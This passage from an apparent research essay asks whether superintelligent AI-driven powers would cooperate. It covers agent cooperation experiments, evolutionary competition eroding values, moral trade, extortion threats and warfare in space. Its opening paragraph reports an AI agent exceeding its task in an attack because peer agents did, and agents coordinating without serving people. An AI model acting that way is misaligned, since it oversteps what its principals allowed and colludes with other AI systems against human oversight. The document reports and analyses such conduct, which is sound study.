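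A shared goal did not guarantee successful cooperation either. All ten agents in each information-sharing game had the same instructions, yet results ranged from 6% of the best possible score for GPT-4.1-mini to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents were supposed to serve one principal, so the low scores are failures of competence or alignment rather than conflicts between owners. Großmann discusses an attack on Hugging Face in which an OpenAI agent went beyond its task because its peers were doing so. This suggests that agents can be ready to coordinate with each other without serving people.

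### What these tests cannot show about superintelligence

Many of the failures came from limitations that a superintelligence should not have. It would understand that an empty reserve cannot regrow, and it would not treat free information as something to sell. These failures are therefore weak evidence that superintelligent systems would cooperate badly. Success by today's agents in the same games would not be strong evidence that superintelligent systems would cooperate well either, because each system would face rivals that were just as good at finding loopholes and hiding their plans.

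The contracts also worked as well as they did partly because the experiments enforced them, so no agent could refuse to pay. Two states would first have to build an enforcer that both trusted and neither could overpower, and the experiments did not test whether they would manage this.

The agents had nothing real to lose, and no owner could overrule them during a negotiation. A government might reject a treaty that its AI recommended, or order its AI to break one. Behaviour may also change with the stakes or the timing. In Payne's games, Claude won every open-ended game against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of the open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A system that shows restraint in a long test could therefore behave very differently in a crisis when it has an hour to act.

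Real powers also have much longer histories than these agents did. The longest fixed-length game had 24 rounds, and in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, agents saw only the last three rounds. States can draw on decades of treaties, broken promises and intelligence about each other. That record could help superintelligent systems predict which promises a rival will keep, but it could also give them reasons for distrust that a new agreement would not quickly remove. Short games between agents that have never met cannot show which effect would be stronger.

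## Whether competition would wear away human values

Powers that never go to war can still compete to grow. If those that put all their resources into growth keep outgrowing those that spend some on art, leisure or kindness, the world could eventually contain very little that people value. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, because the owners who asked only for growth would end up with almost everything.

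### Why growth might crowd out everything else

Bostrom set out this argument in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined a population of minds that can copy and redesign themselves, as digital minds could. Those that spend less on things that don't help them multiply leave more copies, so after many generations nearly all the minds spend nothing on such things. Bostrom thought this could eliminate play and friendship, and perhaps consciousness too, if unconscious programs turned out to do the same work with fewer resources. In that case, the economy could keep growing with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

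In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until the island can barely feed them. From then on, rats that give up art to look for food raise more young, and eventually no artists remain. All the rats would be happier if they agreed to have fewer young and keep their art, but a single group that refused would take over the island.

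Both writers therefore look to an authority over all the competitors, because an agreement among only some of them would let the rest take over. Bostrom again proposes a singleton, which could reward the traits that people value. Alexander concludes that only a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe could protect human values from competition.

Something similar may already have happened. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction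 almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well.

Countries today keep many practices that slow their growth, which seems to be evidence against the argument. Assadi notes, for example, that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But he suspects that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary, because it depends on incomes far above subsistence and on technology changing too fast for the most competitive institutions to spread. If technology stopped improving and populations grew until people were poor again, selection for competitive institutions would be stronger and have more time to work.

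### Hanson's race through space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how selection would shape a civilisation spreading between the stars. In his model, space is nearly empty, with scattered "oases", such as stars, where a colony can grow. Each colony gathers resources and launches "seeds", craft that fly to other oases and found new colonies.

Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because property rights would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, and that technology has stopped improving. Finally, he assumes that the expansion lasts long enough for the frontier to belong to whichever colonists can sustain the highest average speed.

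The number of seeds from one colony that survive to found another is

resources ÷ (cost per seed × seeds launched for each survivor).

At the frontier, the number of seeds from each colony that survive to found new colonies falls to 1. If it were 2, some colonists could launch earlier or fly farther, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would overtake everyone else, so others would have to do the same to keep up. This process stops only when colonies can't spread any faster and still replace themselves. By then, nearly everything a colony gathers goes into seeds that die in flight.

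For example, a colony able to launch a million seeds would send them so far that only one in a million survived. If it could build tougher seeds that faced half the risk over each stretch of the journey, one in a thousand would survive the same trip. The colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a thousand times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' goals, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares this colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists use up the resources that support fast growth but leave much of the starlight and other matter.

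Hanson says the most serious omission in his model may be slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A group travelling at 79% of the frontier's speed would reach about half the volume in the same time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). If it valued something other than speed, it could use resources that the first colonists had ignored.

Hanson's model also leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The model therefore describes what happens if nobody coordinates, but doesn't show that coordination will fail.

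### Copying the winner and spending later

Carl Shulman answered the argument in 2012 with a story about two civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time, close together in an otherwise empty universe. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives.

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost as fast as the Locusts. They could do whatever the Locusts did until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then spend their resources on happy lives. At first they would burn resources to spread faster, since this would leave them with more in the end. They would burn less as empty territory ran out, because extra speed would then gain them little.

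The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after the race. But any probe would already need enormous amounts of data for navigation and engineering, and Shulman suggested that the instructions might add only a billionth to that data. Since data storage would be a small part of the probe, the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. At that rate, by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

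Christiano generalised the argument in *Why might the future be good* (2013). Whatever somebody wants for the distant future, they must first survive and gather resources. One person may want happy people everywhere and another may want copies of themselves, but both will expand, so competition gives neither an advantage. Competition does favour patience, because investors who wait earn more than those who spend early, and Christiano expected the same of political influence. After a thousand years of efficient selection, power would belong to those who had cared from the start about outcomes that far ahead.

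This would eliminate some human desires, especially the wish for comfort in the near future. Christiano expected the remaining long-term preferences to resemble people's stated moral views. He guessed that, by his own values, a compromise among them would be perhaps a tenth as good as getting his way, but probably not as little as a thousandth. He called this a modest loss, although a tenth as good means losing 90% of the value.

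Evolution has not worked like this so far, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals mostly follow drives such as hunger instead of working backwards from a distant goal, so natural selection had to work through those drives to make them multiply. People also cannot copy their values into their children. A foundation has a similar problem, because each new group of employees moves its values back towards those of the population it hires from. AI systems that plan far ahead and build successors with the same goals would have neither limitation.

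Hanson agreed with Shulman that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if it first competed as hard as everyone else, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

### What it costs to hold something back

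Suppose two powers start out equal in size. One reinvests everything and doubles each period, while the other spends some of its resources on its values. The table shows the second power's size as a share of the first's.

| What the second power spends | After 10 doublings | After 66 doublings | After 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% once, at the start | 99% | 99% | 99% |
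| A billionth at every doubling | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |
| 1% at every doubling | 90% | 52% | 0.004% |
| 10% at every doubling | 35% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

If a power spends resources once, the loss doesn't compound, because it grows at full speed afterwards, but regular spending causes a compounding loss, because each round also removes the growth those resources would have produced. If the second power spends 1% at each doubling, its size relative to the first is 0.99ⁿ after *n* doublings.

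The outcome therefore depends heavily on the number of doublings. Hanson estimates that we can see more than 10²⁰ star systems. Growing from one system to that many takes about 66 doublings, although growth within each system would add more. After 66 doublings, a power that had spent 1% each time would still hold about a third of the two powers' combined resources, while one that had spent 10% would hold about a thousandth.

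Postponement works well for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind when they occur. Other values apply throughout the race. A power might refuse to create workers who suffer, or give its workers time for leisure. If this slowed production, it would fall further behind at every doubling than a power that treated workers as badly as efficiency allowed, even if both were perfectly patient.

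One commenter asked Shulman whether the probes might be conscious and experience running out of energy as starving to death. He replied that probes would consist mainly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation compared with what settlers could run later. Even if the probes suffered, the happiness afterwards could greatly outweigh it. That may satisfy someone who adds up happiness over all time, but it doesn't answer anyone who thinks it wrong to cause such suffering at all.

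Similarly, using Bostrom's unconscious workers would not have to mean the end of consciousness. A power could use them during the race and create conscious beings later, provided it still valued consciousness by then.

### Whether goals survive copying

Christiano defended his view again in 2017, against a critic who cited Bostrom's and Alexander's arguments and wanted more research on worlds with many AI systems. Christiano replied that evolution selects for agents that are patient and want resources, and that this selection mostly leaves people's preferences about distant generations unchanged.

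The critic answered that evolution favours replication, and that the agents best at acquiring resources tend to be destructive and competitive. The critic thought evolution was extremely unlikely to push toward any particular set of values, and that even a small deviation from the right ones could be catastrophic. Christiano said that if evolution wasn't pushing toward anything, the agents' own aims would determine the result, which is what people should want. The critic replied that evolution would still produce whatever replicated best in its environment.

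If agents can pass on their goals exactly, Christiano's argument is stronger, because an agent that wants there to be happy people in the future can replicate as well as any other. Otherwise, the critic's argument is stronger, because selection removes colonies that lose the goal of expanding but not those that lose their original reason for expanding. Copying mistakes would then gradually leave expansion as the only goal that all the survivors shared.

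Christiano accepted that evolution might favour particular values if nobody could delegate reliably, or if systems with stable values were very expensive to build. He thought this unlikely, and added that understanding the phenomenon is "precisely the alignment problem". So solving alignment would supply much of what his reply needs. A reader of his 2013 essay pointed out that people would have to build planners free of value drift before much more evolution took place, and give them the altruistic values people still had. The planners would then have to outcompete less patient rivals or at least survive among them.

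How much drift is acceptable depends on how many times the goals are copied. Suppose each new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its parent's goals. Crossing 10 billion light-years in hops of 10 million light-years takes 1,000 generations, so a line of colonies has about a 0.1% chance of losing its goals. In hops of 10 light-years, the journey takes a billion generations and the loss is practically certain. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, similarly contrasts Hanson's model, in which short hops give selection many generations to act on, with settlers who travel long distances at once and would go through only a few generations.

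Finnveden and colleagues expect digital error correction to preserve an institution's values, and Shulman noted that it should help here too. If the chance of losing the goals were one in a trillion per generation, the total risk over a billion generations would be only 0.1%.

But error correction protects only the stored instructions. A power that redesigns its AI to keep up with rivals must also ensure that the new design interprets those instructions the same way. And an AI aligned with its owner follows the owner's current wishes, so if each generation of owners is a little more willing to put growth first, their AI systems will act on that change.

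### Whether defence is cheap

The critic also objected that Shulman's argument assumes whoever settles a place keeps it forever. Agents could still spread by violence, or by getting others to imitate them. A power that stopped competing in order to enjoy its territory might then lose it to one that kept competing.

Suppose two powers have 100 units each, and one unit of defence can stop ten units of attack. Each power then needs only 10 units to protect itself against everything the other has, and can spend the remaining 90 on its values. If one unit of defence stops only one unit of attack, neither can safely spend anything on its values. Even a ten-to-one advantage for defence may not be enough if one power stops growing and the other doesn't. Once the growing power has 1,000 units, the other needs all of its original 100 for defence.

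Shulman thought the enormous distances between stars would help defenders. He accepted that the need for defence could interfere with very long plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. But defenders could at least use their resources quickly to support happy lives, since an attacker cannot take back lives already lived.

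According to Assadi, any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. Assadi treats the patience reply as one case of the last. Before ocean navigation improved, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could ignore competition from farmers, who couldn't reach them. Groups that had competed hard for territory in space might eventually be just as safe and turn to what they valued.

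If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of these conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their all being absent. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no strong defence if both are absent. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%, setting aside extinction and AI takeover. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures, but he thinks anyone who dismisses the possibility needs to be very confident about at least one of the conditions.

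A singleton would solve the problem only for as long as it lasted. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years would cover a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. A lasting agreement between powers could also work, and Christiano expects such deals to become easier to make. But the powers would have to agree on more than peace, since each could still gain by growing in ways the others disliked.

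### Whether expansion ends

The patience reply is strongest if the race has an end. Shulman pointed out that because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached. Without that limit, even the smallest delay would eventually matter. After a trillion trillion light-years, probes that were one part in a trillion slower would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster probes would have surrounded them.

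An end to expansion also gives patient agents a reason to start spending. If they could always get more by investing for another century, they might never spend anything on what they were saving for. Once no empty territory remains, they gain much less by waiting.

But rivals could still compete for territory that somebody already owns after expansion into space ends. Rivals confined to the Solar System would run out of empty space sooner and might then turn on each other. The universe's expansion will eventually carry some galaxies completely out of each other's reach, which would make them safe from one another, but Assadi notes that this will take tens of billions of years. Even then, rivals in the same group of galaxies could still reach each other.

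Other civilisations could restart the competition. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson argues that the only way to keep our descendants from mainly valuing reproduction is to stop evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks this would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also fears that a civilisation that stopped changing would slowly decay while holding on to its old values. Shulman's Eudaimonians would be in less danger of decay, since they would keep competing until the frontier closed, but they too could meet aliens before then.

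Competition can make the future worse even if it leaves everybody's values intact. In Shulman's story, splitting the universe evenly with the Locusts might be only half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it, even if nothing were wasted. Two patient powers could also waste resources trying to outrun each other. If each ended up with half of the reachable galaxies but used up 30% of its share to gain speed, each would keep 35% of the total instead of 50%. They could avoid this loss by agreeing on a division before they set out, provided each could trust the other not to secretly send faster probes.

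## How much of the future's value depends on later cooperation

If two powers use up 30% of their galaxies racing each other, they still keep the other 70%. Other failures of cooperation could destroy far more of the future's value or almost none of it, and people could recover from only some of them.

The loss from a war that ends civilisation is permanent, so a 20% chance of one lowers the expected value of the future by a fifth. Spending on weapons does much less harm if it eventually stops. If rival powers spend 10% of their resources on arms for the first thousand years of a billion-year future and then disarm, they lose about 0.00001% of the total, assuming their resources stay constant. If they never feel safe enough to disarm, they lose 10%.

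Two groups that miss a chance to trade can often trade later, unless one has already used up what the other wanted or a permanent rule forbids it. Carrying out a threat can do worse damage, because it may create something worse than nothing. If a power tortures a million digital minds because its rival refused its demands, making peace the next day doesn't undo the suffering.

All these losses reduce *k*, the share of achievable value that remains after coordination failures. When people want different things, "achievable" has to mean achievable by agreement. If a group gets half of what it wants because another group owns the other half, the shortfall counts as a loss from bad coordination only if some deal would have left both better off.

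### Trades between people with different values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, describes how much people could gain from moral trade. Suppose most people have common-sense moral views and would be almost fully satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the utilitarians settled all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get nearly the best future it could hope for.

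For example, suppose there are 1,000 reachable galaxies and each group starts with half of every one. The majority values only its share of the Milky Way, and the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. Without a trade, each group gets 50% of what it wants. If they swap, the majority gets 100% and the utilitarians get 99.9%. Both groups also gain if the utilitarians start with only 1% of every galaxy, since the utilitarians go from 1% to 99.9% and the majority goes from 99% to 100%. In this second case, *k* would be about 0.01 by the utilitarians' standards without the trade.

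Groups can also trade because they differ in patience or in willingness to take risks. One group might want resources soon, to help people who are already alive, while another doesn't mind waiting. A group willing to take risks might accept a claim on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, and a more cautious group would gladly give up that claim.

Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups at once. Hedonists, who care only about pleasure, and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns half of the resources and values a unit spent on this society 90% as much as a unit spent entirely in its own way. If they pool their resources, each group gets 90% of the value it would get from controlling everything, instead of 50%. If each group valued the shared society only 40% as much, they would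 do better to divide the resources.

Forethought expects much less from trade when two groups both value resources in proportion to how much they have and each wants them used in one very specific way. If one group wants every galaxy full of bliss and another wants every galaxy full of monuments, each can fill half, but neither has anything to offer the other. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists, who want something else.

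The builders of bliss and monuments each get half of what they want. Both find that future disappointing, but their *k* is close to 1 because no agreement could give both of them more. In his summary of the paper, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls trade between people with different values the most likely route to a near-best future. He still guesses that a surviving civilisation will achieve only 5–10% of the best feasible value, leaving aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Like the 10% in his survival calculation, this figure partly reflects losses that have nothing to do with coordination.

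### What threats could cost

Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for projects he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In a trade, by contrast, both sides can walk away and be no worse off than before.

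A small number of executed threats could cancel out a great deal of good. If 99% of resources produce value of 1 per unit and 1% goes to executed threats worth −100 per unit, the average value of a unit is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The future as a whole is then slightly worse than nothing. The average would be 0.89 if executed threats were worth −10 per unit, and 0.98 if they were worth −1. The result therefore depends heavily on how much harm one unit of resources can do.

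The figure could be as low as −100 for several reasons. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. Others say that extra happiness eventually stops adding value, while extra suffering always makes things worse. Intense suffering could also take fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of happiness. That would matter even to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but nobody knows whether it is true of digital minds.

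A power that can commit in advance to carrying out its threats may profit from them even if most fail. Suppose Alice demands 10 units from Bob and would lose 1 unit by carrying out her threat. If Bob gives in with probability *p*, she gains 10*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above about 9%. She could therefore profit on average even if Bob refused nine times out of ten and she carried out the threat each time he refused.

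Threats can also do damage when the victims always give in. Forethought notes that people with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. The resources would still exist, but their new owners would use them for worse ends.

Forethought doubts that the different groups would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable. A power that cares little about anything its rivals can damage has less to gain from a ban than they do, and it might demand payment for signing. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from ordinary refusals to help. But most powers probably care about something a rival could harm, which gives them a common interest in a ban.

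There is little evidence on this, partly because researchers worry that publishing work on threats could encourage people to make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the subject closely. They do not estimate how many resources would go to executed threats, so the 1% in the example is only an illustration.

### Results by moral view

The effect of threats depends on whether a moral view limits how good a future can be, and on how it combines good and bad. Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of good and 100 units of bad, and the limit is 100. If the view subtracts the bad first, 900 units remain and the future still reaches the limit. If it caps the good at 100 and then subtracts the bad, the future is worth 0. If each unit of bad outweighs 20 units of good, the total is far below zero either way, unless the view also limits how bad a future can be.

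Forethought uses these distinctions to ask whether trade would lead to a "mostly great" future, one that achieves most of its possible value. The middle column of the table assumes that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bad subtracted first, bad weighs about as much as good | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
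| Upper limit, bad subtracted first, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit on good, bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad weighs about as much as good | Uncertain, and plausible only if other groups can share the same resources | Unlikely without such sharing |
| No upper limit, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without such sharing |

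Preventing threats helps most on moral views that have an upper limit on how good the future can be, but count bad things separately or give them extra weight. Trade can satisfy these views with few resources, and executed threats are the main thing that could still make the outcome bad. Preventing threats helps less on views with no upper limit, because even in a peaceful world, most resources may belong to people who want to use them differently.

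The last column measures how good the future is, not how well people coordinate. On an unlimited view, a future without threats could be far from great and still have a *k* near 1, because the other owners would never have agreed to anything better.

### Whether most wishes are cheap to satisfy

A supporter of the claim can argue that most people will want only a tiny part of what is available. If a thousand groups could each have nearly everything they want with 0.001% of the reachable resources, all of them together would need only 1%. Small failures of cooperation would then hardly matter, since plenty would be left to make up for any waste. Forethought agrees that some views would take very few resources to satisfy, and thinks people should make sure those views are satisfied.

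But people's wishes may grow with their wealth. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Some might want larger monuments than their rivals have, which no amount of wealth can give to everyone. Great wealth hasn't made people especially generous so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

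People have a reason to bargain early. Today, many would be content with a deal that guaranteed them comfort and security. Once they are extremely rich, they will already have both, and what they still want may be things they can never have enough of. Forethought points out that the same bargaining method could therefore produce very different results at different times.

AI could also make trade much easier. MacAskill thinks superintelligence might make contracts completely reliable and the cost of negotiating them tiny compared with the gains. As discussed earlier, rival powers may be unable to make agreements this reliable. Even if they could, the same technology would help Alice commit to her threats, so reliable contracts help only if people also find a way to discourage extortion.

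Trades could also fail for political reasons. A majority might ban something it doesn't value, even if a minority values it more than anything else. As an analogy, MacAskill notes that most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy. If a few people held all the power, fewer moral views would be represented in any bargaining.

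### Attack and defence between the stars

If distance protects civilisations from one another, disputes are less likely to end in war. Wars are most dangerous while everyone lives on one planet, since a single war could kill them all. Several recent works examine whether spreading through space would remove this danger.

In a video recorded in March 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. A single civilisation controls each galaxy, both have reached the limits of known physics, and they are about equally strong. Wiblin describes the weapons they might use:

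- Giant lasers would strike without warning, but the attacker would aim at where its targets were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.
- Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light could steer towards their targets. At 90% of light speed, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. Defenders would only have to push them slightly off course.
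- Invasion ships would have to slow down before landing, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, so each galaxy would stay with whoever settled it first. The exception is an attacker that sees destroying its rival as a goal in itself. For example, *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with a researcher who studies the far future, suggests that a civilisation that cared only about reducing suffering might attack a neighbour whose way of life caused a lot of it, even if the neighbour's people were happy on average.

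An anonymous critique of Millidge's work, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies errors in the physics but still calls the conclusion probably right. One error concerns how much laser light spreads as it travels. By the critique's formula, an infrared beam from a mirror 1,000 km wide would be about 58 million km across when it reached Andromeda. To focus it on a target a few hundred kilometres across, the mirror would have to be about 100 million km wide, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a width at least a hundred times larger, which doesn't follow from its formula for infrared light. With either figure, correcting the error makes attacks harder.

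The critique also argues that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a gentle push. But accelerating it to 90% of light speed would take at least 10²⁶ joules, about a million times as much. Defence would still take much less energy than attack if defenders saw the projectile in time.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally strong. A civilisation with a million times the resources of its neighbour might overwhelm even a very efficient defence, and one with better technology might have a weapon its neighbour had never thought of. Such differences seem most likely early on, before everyone has reached the limits of technology.

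The balance also changes with distance. Sandberg thinks it would be hard for several hostile parties to share one solar system, while the expansion of the universe makes attack impossible over the greatest distances. In Earth orbit, a missile or debris can arrive within minutes. A missile fired at Mars would take months, so its target might have time to move. He thinks attackers could easily reach nearby stars once interstellar travel improved. Andromeda is therefore a poor guide to the first wars in space, which would be fought over much shorter distances.

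*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a 2025 essay, argues that spreading out could make civilisation less safe. It lists dangers that might destroy a whole galaxy, including self-copying machines and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. If anybody could set it off, each new settlement would add to the risk. With a million independent settlements, each with a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63% per century.

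The essay concludes that people need an extremely effective system of government before they leave for other stars. It gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. A reader called Lukas pointed out that this figure came from a survey about whether vacuum decay could happen in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. He also thought an advanced civilisation could find and destroy hostile machines before they spread too far. He put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space below 50%, mainly because targets can move unpredictably, but he wasn't very confident and was especially worried about vacuum decay.

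Lukas also expected people to find solutions if settling the stars was clearly going to be disastrous. For example, they could send AI monitors with every group of settlers. That would be a good way to reduce the risk of accidents, but rival powers would have to agree on what the monitors should forbid before the settlers left. So if it is possible to cause vacuum decay, *k* depends heavily on cooperation even if conquest is never worthwhile.

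Fear of a surprise attack could also start wars. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives a possible reason why ships moving at extreme speeds might strike first. If a ship's clocks ran 10,000 times slower than ours, its crew could see our civilisation develop in less than a year as they approached. A dangerous rival could emerge so quickly that the crew would have reason to hide or attack. The paper also notes that such a ship could protect itself by moving unpredictably, and settlers around ordinary stars would have far more time to react.

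*First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) shows that the case for striking first can depend on how many civilisations there are. Some models of first strikes include only two. If there may be others, the attacker risks retaliation from an unseen witness. That risk could discourage attacks, but possible witnesses also make it more dangerous to reveal one's position. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the attacker might not learn for thousands of years whether anyone had noticed the attack.

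Distance may remove the reasons for war as well as the means to wage it. *Space settlement and the time of perils* mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have kept peace in South America partly by giving countries less to fight about. It adds that harmful information could still spread to settlements that no weapon can reach.

The strong defences that make war rare could also make it harder to stop a power from carrying out its threats. If a power carried out a threat by creating minds in its own galaxy and torturing them, its rivals might be unable to get through its defences to rescue those minds.

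### Assumptions that put *k* near 1 or far below it

A rough formula can combine the losses. Let *w* be the chance of a war that ends civilisation, *d* the share of resources permanently spent on arms, and *f* the share that goes to executed threats. Let *t* be the value people get from each remaining unit, as a share of what the best agreement would give them, and let *b* be the harm done by each unit spent on threats. For a view that values resources in proportion to the amount,

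k = (1 − w) × [t × (1 − d − f) − b × f].

The first row of the table assumes a 2% chance of a final war, 1% of resources spent on arms, 98% of the possible value from trade, and no threats carried out. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | *k* |
|---|---|
| Safe and cooperative world | 0.95 |
| Chance of a final war is 30% | 0.68 |
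| Missed trades halve the value of each unit | 0.49 |
| 1% of resources go to threats, with harm of 1 per unit | 0.93 |
| 0.1% of resources go to threats, with harm of 100 per unit | 0.85 |
| 1% of resources go to threats, with harm of 100 per unit | −0.04 |

Someone who thinks that value has a low upper limit and that good can offset bad would care much less about arms spending and missed trades, because enough value would usually remain to reach the limit. For them, *k* would be about 0.98 in the first row and 0.70 in the second, though a final war would still destroy all the value.

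For someone without such a limit, *k* can be near 1 in two kinds of world. In one, people want different things and make nearly all the trades open to them. In the other, they all want the same resources for incompatible purposes, so few trades are possible and better coordination would add little. In both, the risk of war must also be low, and very few threats can end up being carried out.

The value of *k* is far lower for a minority that needs a trade and can't get one, such as the utilitarians who would have gone from 1% to 99.9%. It is also low if the powers fight before they spread out, or if one settlement can destroy all the others. For anyone who thinks suffering weighs much more than happiness, *k* can be negative even in a world without wars that puts 99% of its resources to good use.
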